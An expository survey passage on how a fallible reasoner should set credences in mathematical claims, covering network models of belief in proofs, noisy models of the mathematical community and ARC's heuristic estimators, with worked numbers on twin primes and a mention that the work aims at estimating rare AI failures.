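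Hume went further and argued that an estimate of one's own reliability is also a fallible judgement, so it needs a correction, which needs another, and so on until no confidence remains. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, which reviews how philosophers have received the argument, quotes David Stove's opinion that it is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". The regress does look like a mistake, because the true error rate may be lower than the estimate as well as higher. Suppose a reasoner thinks its error rate is 1% per step, which gives a proof of 100 steps a 37% chance of being free of errors. If it then decides that the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the chance rises to 41%, because the lower rate raises the chance by more than the higher rate reduces it.

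Longer proofs are more likely to contain an error, and this doesn't depend on the regress. But a flawed proof can still have a true conclusion. Suppose a reader gives a theorem a credence of 0.5 and then reads a 50-step proof in which each step has an independent 1% chance of error. The proof has a 0.61 probability of being free of errors. If a flaw would leave the reader's credence at 0.5, the overall credence should be about 0.80.

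### Separate routes to a conclusion

A second proof helps because both would have to fail. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, an early version of their paper, compare one chain of 2k steps with two independent chains of k steps:

- The single chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k).
- Both short chains fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)^k)².

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a single chain of 100 steps fails with probability 0.63, while two chains of 50 steps both fail with probability 0.16.

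The gain is smaller if the chains share steps. If they share the first ten, an error there ruins both, and the probability that neither works rises from 0.16 to 0.19. Reading the same proof twice also helps less than the formula implies, since a reader may miss the same error again.

### Belief on a network of claims

The claims in most proofs form a network, rather than a single chain or two separate ones, because an author may use one lemma at several later points. Viteri and DeDeo model a reader who works through such a network and gradually decides what to believe. Their model is about how people come to accept a finished proof, not how they find one.

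At any moment, the reader regards each claim as either true or false. The reader picks a claim and looks at its neighbours, which are the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. Let D be the number of neighbours with the same status minus the number with the opposite status. In one version of the rule, the reader changes the claim's status with probability

1/(1 + e^(2βD)).

(The simulations use a slightly different rule, but Viteri and DeDeo found that such details make no significant difference.) The number β is the coupling strength, which determines how much neighbours influence each other. If a claim has a single neighbour and agrees with it, the formula gives the probability that the reader wrongly separates the two:

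ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β)).

This is the error rate of one step. It is 0.5 when β is 0, about 0.1 when β is 1.1, and about 0.01 when β is 2.3. The reader's credence in a claim is the fraction of the time that the reader regards it as true.

Each neighbour that seems true multiplies the odds on a claim by e^(2β), and each that seems false divides them by the same factor. The factor is 99 at a 1% error rate. If all three neighbours of a claim seem true, the odds in its favour are 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, so a claim can become far more certain than any single step leading to it.

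A reader's confidence in a claim can depend on its consequences as well as its premises. If the reader believes a consequence, the claim becomes more credible. Viteri and DeDeo call this direction of support abduction, after the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The proof runs only from axioms to theorem, so it contains no abduction, but a reader may use abduction to judge whether the proof is right. The two directions can have different strengths, β_dep for support from premises and β_imp for support from consequences. Suppose a believed premise multiplies the odds of a claim by 9, and a believed consequence multiplies them by 3. A claim with one believed premise and one rejected consequence then has odds of 9 to 3 in its favour, a credence of 0.75.

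### Trees and loops

In the base example, g depends on r and s, r depends on p, and s depends on q. This network is a tree, meaning that there is only one route between any two claims. At a 10% error rate, p and g have the same status with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, because they agree if both links hold or if both fail. In general, two claims n links apart in a tree agree with probability

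(1 + (1 − 2ε)^n)/2.

For twenty links and a 10% error rate, this is 0.506, hardly better than chance. Lowering the error rate helps only gradually, and for any error rate above zero, claims far enough apart have almost no influence on each other.

Now suppose that s depends on p instead of q. Two routes then lead from p to g, one through r and one through s. As a result, p and g agree with probability 0.95, which is higher than the 0.9 for a single direct link.

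In a large network, the influence along each route still shrinks exponentially with the route's length, but the number of routes may grow exponentially with distance. At some error rate, the growth balances the shrinkage, and one claim can influence another at any distance. Below that rate, belief in the whole network quickly approaches certainty. Viteri and DeDeo call this jump an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with physics. The same equations describe how iron suddenly becomes magnetic as it cools.

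A tree can't show the jump because only one link joins a branch to the rest. Every claim in the branch can switch to "false" while only that link connects claims of opposite status. In a richly linked network, a large group of claims can't switch without contradicting many neighbours, which is very unlikely at a low error rate.

The figure of 0.95 depends on a questionable simplification, however. In the base example, g follows only if r and s are both true, but the model treats each as a separate reason to believe g. If a reader is sure of p and needs both r and s, three steps have to be correct (from p to r, from p to s, and from both to g), and the probability of that is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Viteri and DeDeo know that treating r and s as separate reasons isn't deductive logic, and they defend it as a heuristic that readers plausibly use.

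### Real proofs as networks

To test whether actual proofs have enough loops, Viteri and DeDeo analysed 48 proofs that mathematicians had written with Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Coq stores a proof as a tree. They merged the copies of each repeated piece into a single node, which created the loops. They stopped expanding most of the networks once those networks had more than 10,000 nodes.

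The early version of the paper also covers four texts that people wrote without a computer: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. It links two claims in these texts only where the author explicitly cites the earlier one. The later version drops Spinoza and adds a modern algebra textbook and a research article. The Coq version of the *Elements* has nearly 400 nodes for every numbered claim in Euclid, and people presumably reason at a level of detail between the two.

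The networks have a similar shape. Most claims depend on only a few others, typically three in the Coq proof of the Four Colour Theorem (that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ). But the number of later claims that use a given claim varies enormously. The probability that d other claims use it is roughly proportional to d^(−α), with an average α of 2.15 in the Coq proofs. If α is 2, claims with a hundred uses are a hundred times rarer than claims with ten, but they still occur. These heavily used claims create many of the extra routes.

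This pattern can arise when authors reuse parts of earlier work. In one standard model of network growth, each new claim depends on some earlier claims and also on some of their premises. If a new claim uses both a lemma and one of the lemma's premises, there are two routes from that premise to the new claim.

Viteri and DeDeo then simulated the reader. As the error rate falls from 0.5, belief in the theorem rises from 0.5 and jumps to near certainty at an error rate of very roughly 10%. With a 1% error rate, 36 of the 48 Coq proofs produce a credence above 0.99, and so more confidence in the theorem than in any single step. Some of the results at that error rate are:

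| Text or theorem | Nodes | Credence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (Coq) | 28,984 | above 0.999 |
| Uncountability of the real numbers (Coq) | 14,574 | 0.996 |
| Four Colour Theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | 0.989 |
| Algorithm for the greatest common divisor (Coq) | 10,792 | 0.932 |
| Euclid's *Elements* (Greek text) | 475 | above 0.999 |
| Spinoza's *Ethics* | 572 | 0.906 |
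| Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem | 142 | 0.941 |

For comparison, a chain of 142 steps would have only a 0.24 probability of being error-free. Wiles's proof does worse than Euclid's because he doesn't cite common lemmas every time he relies on them, so the network lacks heavily used claims. Some Coq proofs do worse than others partly because the theorem rests directly on claims with few other connections.

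These results show that, given the model, the proofs have the right structure for a jump. But readers may not have beliefs about every node in a Coq network. Some nodes stand for things like the number 2, and hardly anyone reads a proof at that level of detail. The similar pattern in Euclid's own text is more convincing than the pattern in the Coq networks, despite their many nodes, because the nodes in Euclid's text are claims that a reader does consider.

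### Modules

Disbelief can spread through a network just as belief can. If doubt about one lemma could spread to everything else, a reader would have to settle the whole proof at once. Viteri and DeDeo found that proofs limit this spread because they consist of modules, which are groups of claims with many links among themselves and few to the outside. In Euclid, for example, the results about even and odd numbers form one module.

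They measured the effect by comparing the probability of switching the status of every claim in a module with that of switching the same number of claims picked at random from the whole network. The random switch contradicts many more neighbours, so it is far less likely. For ten claims and an error rate of about 12%, the switch within a module is typically about e^100 times more likely than the random one.

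A reader can therefore become confident in one module while still doubting the others. This suits a bounded reasoner, who can't keep a long proof in mind. But a reader who starts with a credence close to 0.5 may end up entirely believing some modules and entirely rejecting others, and the few links between them may be too weak to resolve the conflict.

Modules also help explain why mathematicians distinguish local errors, which an expert can repair without changing the rest of a proof, from global errors, which may ruin it. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that local errors tend to occur deep inside a module, where other lines of reasoning remain, and global errors at the few claims that connect modules. A reader with limited time might do well to check those connecting claims first.

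### Too much trust in the conclusion

In the model, more confidence in one direction of reasoning can reduce confidence in the proof. For the Four Colour Theorem, when deduction and abduction both have an error rate of 10%, the reader's overall credence is a little above 0.9. If the deductive error rate stays at 10% while abduction becomes more reliable, the credence rises at first, but it starts to fall when the abductive error rate reaches about 1%. At 0.01%, it is below 0.9.

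Viteri and DeDeo call this the abductive paradox. Suppose a claim has one premise that the reader believes and one consequence that the reader doubts. If deduction and abduction both have an error rate of 10%, the odds on the claim are 9 to 9, and the premise can keep the reader from rejecting it. If the abductive error rate falls to 0.01%, the odds become 9 to 9,999 and the reader rejects the claim. The doubt then spreads down towards the axioms, and even excellent axioms have too little influence to stop it. The reader decides that the theorem is too strange to be true and that the proof must contain a mistake.

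Too much trust in deduction has a similar effect. A reader who happens to doubt one step will then doubt everything that depends on it, and plausible consequences can't restore belief in the step. The jump to confidence needs influence in both directions, because two theorems that rest on the same lemma can support each other only if belief in one theorem strengthens belief in the lemma, and belief in the lemma strengthens belief in the other theorem.

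### Whether the confidence is deserved

Viteri and DeDeo describe how confidence forms and say explicitly that they don't offer a standard for when it is justified. If a theorem with an error in its proof has many plausible consequences, belief in it could spread just as explosively. Confidence in Alfred Kempe's proof of the Four Colour Theorem was misplaced, although the theorem is true. Kempe published the proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890.

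The update rule doesn't favour truth. If every claim in the network switched between true and false, the same neighbours would still agree. Below the critical error rate, the network mostly amplifies the reader's initial attitude. The reader ends up believing the proof because the simulation starts with a mild bias in its favour, usually a credence of 0.75 in each claim. By symmetry, a reader who started at 0.25 would become about as certain that the theorem is false.

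Spinoza's *Ethics* gives another reason for caution. It argues in the style of Euclid for a system of metaphysics that few philosophers accept today, yet the simulated reader ends up 91% confident in it. This is lower than for most of the mathematical texts, but still high. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that one would need a collection of invalid proofs for comparison to find out whether their structure prevents the jump in confidence.

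They also didn't test the model on people reading proofs. They cite studies in which students used non-deductive evidence to judge mathematical claims. In one, computed examples made advanced doctoral students more confident in a claim even after they had had time to study a valid proof. This supports the idea that confidence has several sources, but not the specific rule or the predicted jump. The model's error rate may also reflect how reliable readers think they are rather than how reliable they actually are, in which case overconfidence alone could produce the jump.

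### Mathematicians as a noisy process

Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, ask what a rational reasoner should believe if all mathematical reasoning is fallible. They represent the community of mathematicians as a machine whose steps are partly random. The machine has a list of open questions and a list of accepted claims. In each round, it adds questions, works on the open ones, and moves the answered ones to the list of claims. It may occasionally withdraw a claim.

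A question consists of a formal system and a string of symbols. There are four possible answers: the string is a theorem, its negation is a theorem, the string is undecidable in that system, or it isn't a sentence. Because the machine makes mistakes, two runs can give different answers to the same question. Wolpert and Kinney assume that the probabilities of the answers converge as the machine keeps running. They write *P* for these long-run probabilities, so *P*(*a*) is the probability that mathematicians in the far future will accept *a* as a theorem.

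In this model, unlike in ordinary probability theory, a theorem can have a probability below 1, because the community may fail to recognise it. Wolpert and Kinney suggest that noise may solve the problem of logical omniscience, because a noisy reasoner might know only finitely many theorems at or above any given level of confidence. If each step in a single chain has a 1% chance of error, for example, only proofs of at most 68 steps are more likely than not to be error-free. They leave the general claim to future work.

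To get from these probabilities to rational credences, they assume that mathematicians' present credences match what their successors will eventually conclude. They make this very strong assumption for simplicity. If the starting probabilities are wrong, Bayesian reasoning by itself gives no advantage. And if future mathematicians keep making the same mistake, credences that match their conclusions will be mistaken too. In a later paper, *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science*, Wolpert and Kinney (2022) compare the human reasoner with an "oracle", a second process that decides whether the reasoner's answers are valid.

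### From consequences back to premises

Within this framework, abduction has a short justification. Suppose that a would be more likely if b were true, so P(a | b) > P(a). Multiplying both sides by P(b) gives

P(a and b) > P(a)P(b),

and dividing by P(a) gives P(b | a) > P(b). So if mathematicians discover that a is true, they should become more confident in b.

If b implies a, then P(b | a) is P(b)/P(a). Suppose mathematicians have a credence of 0.3 in an axiom and 0.5 in one of its consequences. If they establish the consequence by other means, their credence in the axiom should rise to 0.6. If their credence in the consequence was already 0.9, their credence in the axiom should rise only to 0.33. A surprising consequence therefore supports a premise much more than an expected consequence does. For Viteri and DeDeo's reader, every believed consequence multiplies the odds by the same factor,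 however surprising it is.

The difference matters for one of Viteri and DeDeo's own examples, the proof in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* that 1 + 1 = 2. The proof plausibly supports the book's axioms rather than removing anyone's doubts about arithmetic. But everyone was already certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so by the calculation above, that fact can't raise anyone's credence in the axioms. Readers learned instead that the axioms lead to the right answer, when for all they knew the axioms might have led to a wrong one. A logically omniscient reader would have known this without reading the proof.

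### Several proofs of one claim

Wolpert and Kinney also work out when a further line of reasoning should increase confidence. Suppose mathematicians already have some arguments for a claim a and then accept another. They should compare two probabilities, each of which takes the earlier arguments into account:

- α, the probability that they would accept the new argument if a is a theorem
- β, the probability that they would accept it if a is not a theorem (this β has nothing to do with the coupling strength).

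By Bayes' theorem, the new argument multiplies the odds on a by α/β, so it raises confidence exactly when α is greater than β. For example, suppose a starts with even odds and each of two independent arguments has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The first raises the odds to 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75, and the second raises them to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9.

If the second argument restates the first, anyone who accepts the first will accept the second whether or not a is a theorem. Both probabilities are then 1, so the credence stays at 0.75. If α is smaller than β, the second argument lowers the credence, as when Pollock's jokers Bill and Stew agree on something surprising. The condition therefore covers both sides of the dispute about whether reasons accrue.

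Wolpert and Kinney assume very little. They define a "proof path" as a set of claims for which α is at least β, so their result that additional proof paths never lower confidence follows almost directly from the definition. Estimating α and β for actual arguments is difficult, especially when nobody knows how the arguments are related. Heuristic estimators handle such cases by presuming the arguments are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

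## Heuristic estimators: combining partial arguments into a number

Number theorists can often estimate a quantity well long before anyone can prove much about it. They do this by presuming that things are unrelated unless they can see a connection. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu, working at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, ask whether a program could do the same.

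Their heuristic estimator takes a precisely defined quantity X and a list of arguments π1, …, πn, and returns a best guess, written

Ẽ(X, π1, …, πn).

If X is 1 when some sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the estimator's guess for X is a credence in that sentence. A heuristic estimator generalises a proof checker, which gives no verdict on a sentence until it receives a complete proof. The estimator returns a number even without any arguments, and that number may change when an argument is added. It combines the arguments it is given but, like a proof checker, doesn't search for them.

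The default rule is the presumption of independence. If no argument shows how X and Y are related, the estimator multiplies its estimates of X and Y to estimate XY. For two events, it multiplies their probabilities to estimate the probability that both occur. The mathematician Terence Tao described the same rule informally in 2012.

### Twin primes below one million

A twin prime pair consists of two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to know how many numbers n below a million start such a pair.

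By the prime number theorem, a number close to n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, this is about 1 in 14. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln n)². Summing this over every n below a million gives about 6,247 such pairs.

But the two events are related. If n is a prime above 2, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too. Independence implies that both numbers are odd a quarter of the time, but they are both odd half the time. Correcting for this doubles the estimate.

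Divisibility by 3 lowers it again. Independence implies that neither number is a multiple of 3 with probability (2/3)², or 4/9. In fact, n must leave a remainder of 2 on division by 3, because a remainder of 0 makes n a multiple of 3 and a remainder of 1 makes n + 2 one. The true probability is therefore 1/3, which is 3/4 of 4/9. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning multiplies the estimate by

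p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

The true number of pairs is 8,169, and the estimates compare with it as follows:

| Primes taken into account | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,247 | 1,922 too low |
| 2 | 12,494 | 4,325 too high |
| 2 and 3 | 9,370 | 1,201 too high |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 | 616 too high |
| All | 8,248 | 79 too high |

The last estimate is about as accurate as one could hope for, because if primes were scattered at random with these densities, the count would typically differ from its average by about 90.

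Christiano and colleagues distinguish this kind of chance variation from the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. For example, presuming independence again for primes that differ by 1 instead of 2 gives about 6,247 pairs below a million, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. That probability allows for chance variation but not for the overlooked connection, which is that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The only such pair is therefore 2 and 3.

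### What an estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Four of them have exact definitions:

- Constants: Ẽ(c, π1, …, πn) = c for any number c.
- Linearity: Ẽ(aX + bY, π1, …, πn) = aẼ(X, π1, …, πn) + bẼ(Y, π1, …, πn).
- Respect for proofs: if there is a proof that X ≥ 0, one can turn it into an argument π* such that Ẽ(X, π*, π1, …, πn) ≥ 0, whatever the other arguments are.
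- Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments doesn't change the estimate.

The other two are informal. An irrelevant argument shouldn't change the estimate, and the estimator should presume independence when the arguments give no reason to think two quantities are related. Nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason" precisely enough for a program.

These conditions don't require logical omniscience. The estimate for the constant 4 must be 4, but the estimate for 2 × 2 may be a different number until an argument proves that 2 × 2 = 4. Linearity and respect for proofs then require the two estimates to be equal.

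The condition on repetition partly addresses Pollock's worry about counting the same reason twice. But a reworded copy of an argument isn't strictly a repetition, so it presumably falls under the informal condition on irrelevance.

### Estimators that fall short

Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator with all six properties. The simplest one they consider accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint between the best two. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, but have such complicated definitions that nobody can prove anything else about them. Then each of the quantities

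AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B, (1 − A)(1 − B)

gets an estimate of 1/2, for a total of 2. But exactly one of the four is 1 and the rest are 0, so the total should be 1. This estimator violates linearity. It also violates the presumption of independence, which would give each product 1/4.

Another simple method estimates how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Such a circuit computes a 0 or 1 from input bits using gates such as "and" and "or". The method treats the inputs of every gate as independent. In one small circuit, two "and" gates feed a final gate that outputs 1 when they differ. The method gives each "and" gate a probability of 3/8, and the output a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47. The true value is 0.25, because the "and" gates share an input. The method takes no arguments, so pointing out the shared input can't change its estimate.

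Cumulant propagation does take arguments. It works through a calculation step by step and tracks how some of the intermediate values vary together. Each argument adds relationships to track, and the method sets all the others to zero. It can give a negative estimate for a square, so it does not respect proofs, but it has every other desired property.

For example, let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but no argument mentions X and Z together. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

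6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

With Cov(X, Z) set to zero, the estimate is −1.2. Setting it to zero is a mistake because X and Z both follow Y closely, so they can't be unrelated. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to compute such defaults efficiently for relationships among many variables. Replacing every negative estimate of a square with zero throws away information, and a simple version of this fix violates linearity.

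### Combining two arguments

With twin primes, each argument multiplied the estimate by a factor. The same approach can combine arguments that seem to compete. One example involves a set of towns joined by one-way roads, each with a positive weight. The weight of a round trip that visits every town once is the product of the weights of its roads. The task is to estimate the total weight of all such trips, which is extremely hard to calculate.

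The average weight of all the roads gives a first estimate, S0. One argument looks at the roads leading out of each town separately and gives S_out. Another looks at the roads leading into each town and gives S_in. Presuming independence once more, Christiano and colleagues combine the three into

S_in × S_out / S0.

If S0 is 100, and one argument alone would change it to 50 and the other alone would change it to 80, the combined estimate is 40. Pollock's formula for Herman's two medical tests has the same form when written in odds instead of probabilities.

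The combined estimate was more accurate than S_in or S_out alone for many kinds of network. But when a few roads had most of the weight, it was much worse than even S0. To derive the estimate, we imagine drawing roads at random in proportion to their weight, and check whether the draw includes exactly one road out of each town and exactly one into each town. Drawing a heavy road twice makes both conditions fail, so they aren't independent. After a correction for repeated roads, the estimate was typically much better than S_in or S_out. Pollock would have waited for information about how the two arguments interact. An estimator uses a default instead, and if the default is wrong, someone has to find the interaction.

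### Valid arguments that mislead

The argument from parity is correct, but on its own it more than doubles the error in the estimated number of twin primes. The argument from divisibility by 3 also makes the estimate worse on its own, lowering it from 6,247 to 4,685. The estimate improves only when both arguments are applied.

Whoever selects the arguments can exploit this. They can get a high estimate of 12,494 by presenting only parity, or a low one of about 4,124 by presenting every odd prime and leaving out parity. Both selections contain only valid arguments, yet the estimates differ by a factor of three.

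Proofs don't have this problem. A proof remains valid whatever arguments are added to it, and regardless of who found it or why. An estimator's output is that secure only where something has been proved. Counting the twin primes one by one would prove that there are 8,169, and respect for proofs would then fix the estimate permanently. Until then, a new argument can raise or lower it.

A better estimator wouldn't remove the difficulty. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, with no evidence for either value, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. But ignoring the proof would be unreasonable, since it establishes one term.

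More arguments don't always help either. Christiano and colleagues consider an infinite sum in which the nth term is 1/n^s or −1/n^s, with s between 1/2 and 1 and no pattern in the signs. Such a sum is almost certainly finite, but its positive terms add up to infinity. Someone can therefore push the estimate as high as they like by revealing enough positive terms, no matter how many terms an opponent has already revealed.

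A debate between two sides does not guarantee a good result either. Suppose that a third of the terms are 2/n^s and the rest are −1/n^s, and that two debaters take turns, one revealing positive terms and the other negative ones. The positive terms are rarer but twice as large, so the first debater gains more per turn. The estimate therefore grows forever, although the sum is finite.

An estimator receives only the arguments, so it can't use the obvious remedy, which is to consider how someone chose them. If an advocate of high numbers has searched hard and found only a weak argument, that is some evidence for a lower number. Christiano and colleagues think the worst problems affect only badly behaved quantities like these sums. For twin primes, presenting the corrections for all primes can end the dispute. They expect no later argument to change that estimate much, and say it would be a major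 surprise in number theory if one did.

### Does every truth have an argument in its favour?

Christiano and colleagues doubt that twin primes could stop appearing beyond some point by mere coincidence. They conjecture that, for a suitable estimator, every true sentence is plausible. A sentence is plausible if there is some probability above zero such that, whatever arguments one has seen against it, further arguments can bring its probability back to at least that level. They call an estimator sound if every true sentence is plausible for it.

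This claim is stronger than it seems. Suppose each case of a law about all whole numbers has an independent probability of 0.999. The probability that every case holds is then zero. The claim therefore implies that if the law is true, there is an argument that the probabilities of later cases approach 1 quickly enough.

The history of Fermat's last theorem offers some support. Presuming independence, one would expect a³ + b³ = c³ to have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, though very rare ones. It has none. The expectation fails because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there can't be any large ones, and the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

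The presumption does better for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the presumption predicts that solutions are rare but infinite in number. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Sometimes the explanation for a pattern takes a long time to find. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. The squares of odd primes always leave a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers together are split equally between the two remainders, the primes alone must leave 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues believe that nobody recognised this argument for many decades.

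They also sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. This is weak evidence for the general claim because, as they acknowledge, they judged for themselves which arguments were convincing. Without a working estimator, there is no independent way to check whether an argument counts.

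They also raise several objections. An estimator can be sound for uninteresting reasons, for example because it never assigns a probability of zero without a disproof, or always follows the longest argument. The conjecture is therefore interesting only for estimators that also meet the other conditions and don't just extrapolate from checked cases.

Another objection is that some truths seem to have no reason behind them. Some numbers have binary digits that no program can predict better than chance, so a correct statement of the first k digits can't get a probability much above 2^−k. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that the minimum probability should halve with each additional bit in the sentence's length. This seems reasonable, because it takes about k bits to state k unpredictable digits.

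The hardest case is the consistency of a strong formal system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. There are infinitely many proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly does. A sound estimator therefore needs an argument that makes consistency plausible, and one might come from self-trust. An estimator that trusts itself would raise its estimate of X when shown that an argument for X exists, even without seeing the argument. ZFC can prove that every finite set of its own axioms has a consistency proof, so such an estimator might conclude that the whole system is consistent.

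Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from trusting itself in this way. Christiano and colleagues speculate that it may not apply here, because the estimator would treat the existence of an argument for X as a reason to believe X that other reasons can outweigh, so it wouldn't have to assign a high probability to "if there is an argument for X, then X". The twin primes example suggests a difficulty. There is a valid argument for 12,494 and another for 4,124, so the existence of an argument may be very little reason to change an estimate.

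### Can an estimator predict its own errors?

Neyman devoted a chapter of his 2024 thesis to estimating Boolean circuits, focusing on linearity and respect for proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton, Neyman and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any it could predict.

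Their example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5, or 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is the correct value, 78.

Before seeing any of these proofs, the estimator should expect its later estimates to be 90 on average. The iterated estimation property states this in general. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of it, then

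Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

The estimator is a program, so the inner estimate is itself a mathematical quantity that can be estimated. The property only rules out predicting the change using the arguments in Π′. Someone who knows more arguments may still be able to predict it. For example, anyone who knows about parity can predict that the first estimate of the twin primes will rise.

A related property, error orthogonality, covers patterns in the errors. Suppose the estimate of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of another quantity X was high. Adding a multiple of the second estimate to the first would then improve it. To exclude this, the estimator must satisfy

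Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π1), Π2) = 0

whenever Π1 and Π2 are parts of Π.

These conditions concern what the estimator predicts about itself, and a programmer might be able to meet them by a trick. The program could recognise any question about its own later estimate and return its current one. It would then satisfy iterated estimation without estimating any better. Nobody knows whether this trick is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. The conditions also help little in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case refers to the estimator's own code.

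Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective version that measures actual errors over a range of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is zero. For example, suppose each quantity Y is 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b is right on average, and its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates. But its error is 2a, which anyone who knows a can predict exactly, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to a.

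This version caused problems in both test cases. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for products of correlated normal variables is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, which probably takes far too long. The other case was the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column. An estimator that was accurate with respect to three simple predictors sometimes gave negative values for matrices with only positive entries. A more natural estimator avoided this but wasn't accurate. They concluded that the objective approach is unlikely to succeed, and left open how to state the principle properly.

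### Competing with random sampling

One can also estimate a quantity by checking random cases. If one draws 10,000 numbers below a million, about 82 of them will start a twin prime pair, give or take 9. Multiplying the count by 100 gives an estimate of the total that is typically off by about 900 pairs. This is better than the first three estimates in the table above and worse than the last two, so arguments can beat sampling if there are enough of them.

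Sampling is inductive, because it assumes that unchecked cases resemble the checked ones. Christiano and colleagues want a deductive method, which draws its estimate from the structure of the problem. (Logical inductors, which set credences through a market of strategies, also learn inductively, and would come to trust heuristic arguments only after seeing them predict well.)

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer, illustrates the difference by estimating an average score for the numbers up to 2^30. A number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 600 of 1,000 checked numbers score 1 and the other 400 score −1, a sampling method estimates an average of 0.2. A deductive method that treats the scores as unrelated keeps its default of zero for every unchecked number, so it estimates 200/2^30, or about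 0.0000002. If numbers scoring 1 really were more common, the deductive method would miss this until someone supplied an argument for it.

In 2025 the group adopted a more concrete goal, which Neyman calls the matching sampling principle in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). For each kind of program that turns inputs into numbers, such as a neural network, there should be a deductive estimator of the average output, and for each particular program, a reasonably short explanation of its structure. Given this explanation and the time it takes to run the program k times, the estimator should have a squared error no larger than that expected from averaging k random outputs. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, the principle requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the program.

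Neyman gives an example of why this might be possible. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, while presuming independence gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling can detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. The difference might arise because some gates share inputs, and the explanation can then include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the difference is a coincidence among their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list the ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination.

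The group is interested in this because of rare failures of AI systems. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, observing it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the estimates takes about three million runs.

By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center had reported a deductive method that matches sampling at estimating the volume of the overlap between random half-spaces (a half-space is everything on one side of a plane). It had also extended the method to the permanents of random matrices and to how often random logical formulas are true. Winer's later overview reports an estimator for simple neural networks with random weights that is more efficient than sampling on average. This estimator uses cumulant propagation, the method that can give negative estimates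 for squares, so an estimator can apparently do well on typical problems without respecting all proofs. The Center has also started a public contest to improve on this estimator.

Trained networks are harder than networks with random weights, which have little structure to explain. *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments with small language models, in which methods that used a model's internal structure beat plain sampling but lost to the best methods that didn't use it. Winer acknowledges that the group has no general way to describe the structure in a trained network, and doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. He writes that it would be "a huge red flag" if the group kept failing to find good examples.

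## Logical inductors: beliefs set by a market of strategies

A heuristic estimator needs someone to supply its arguments. A reasoner without such help still has to set credences on sentences it hasn't proved, and the laws of probability require too much of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose that digit is a 7. "The digit is a 7" is then a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A reasoner that obeys this rule must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated a digit of π.

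### Two ways to relax the laws

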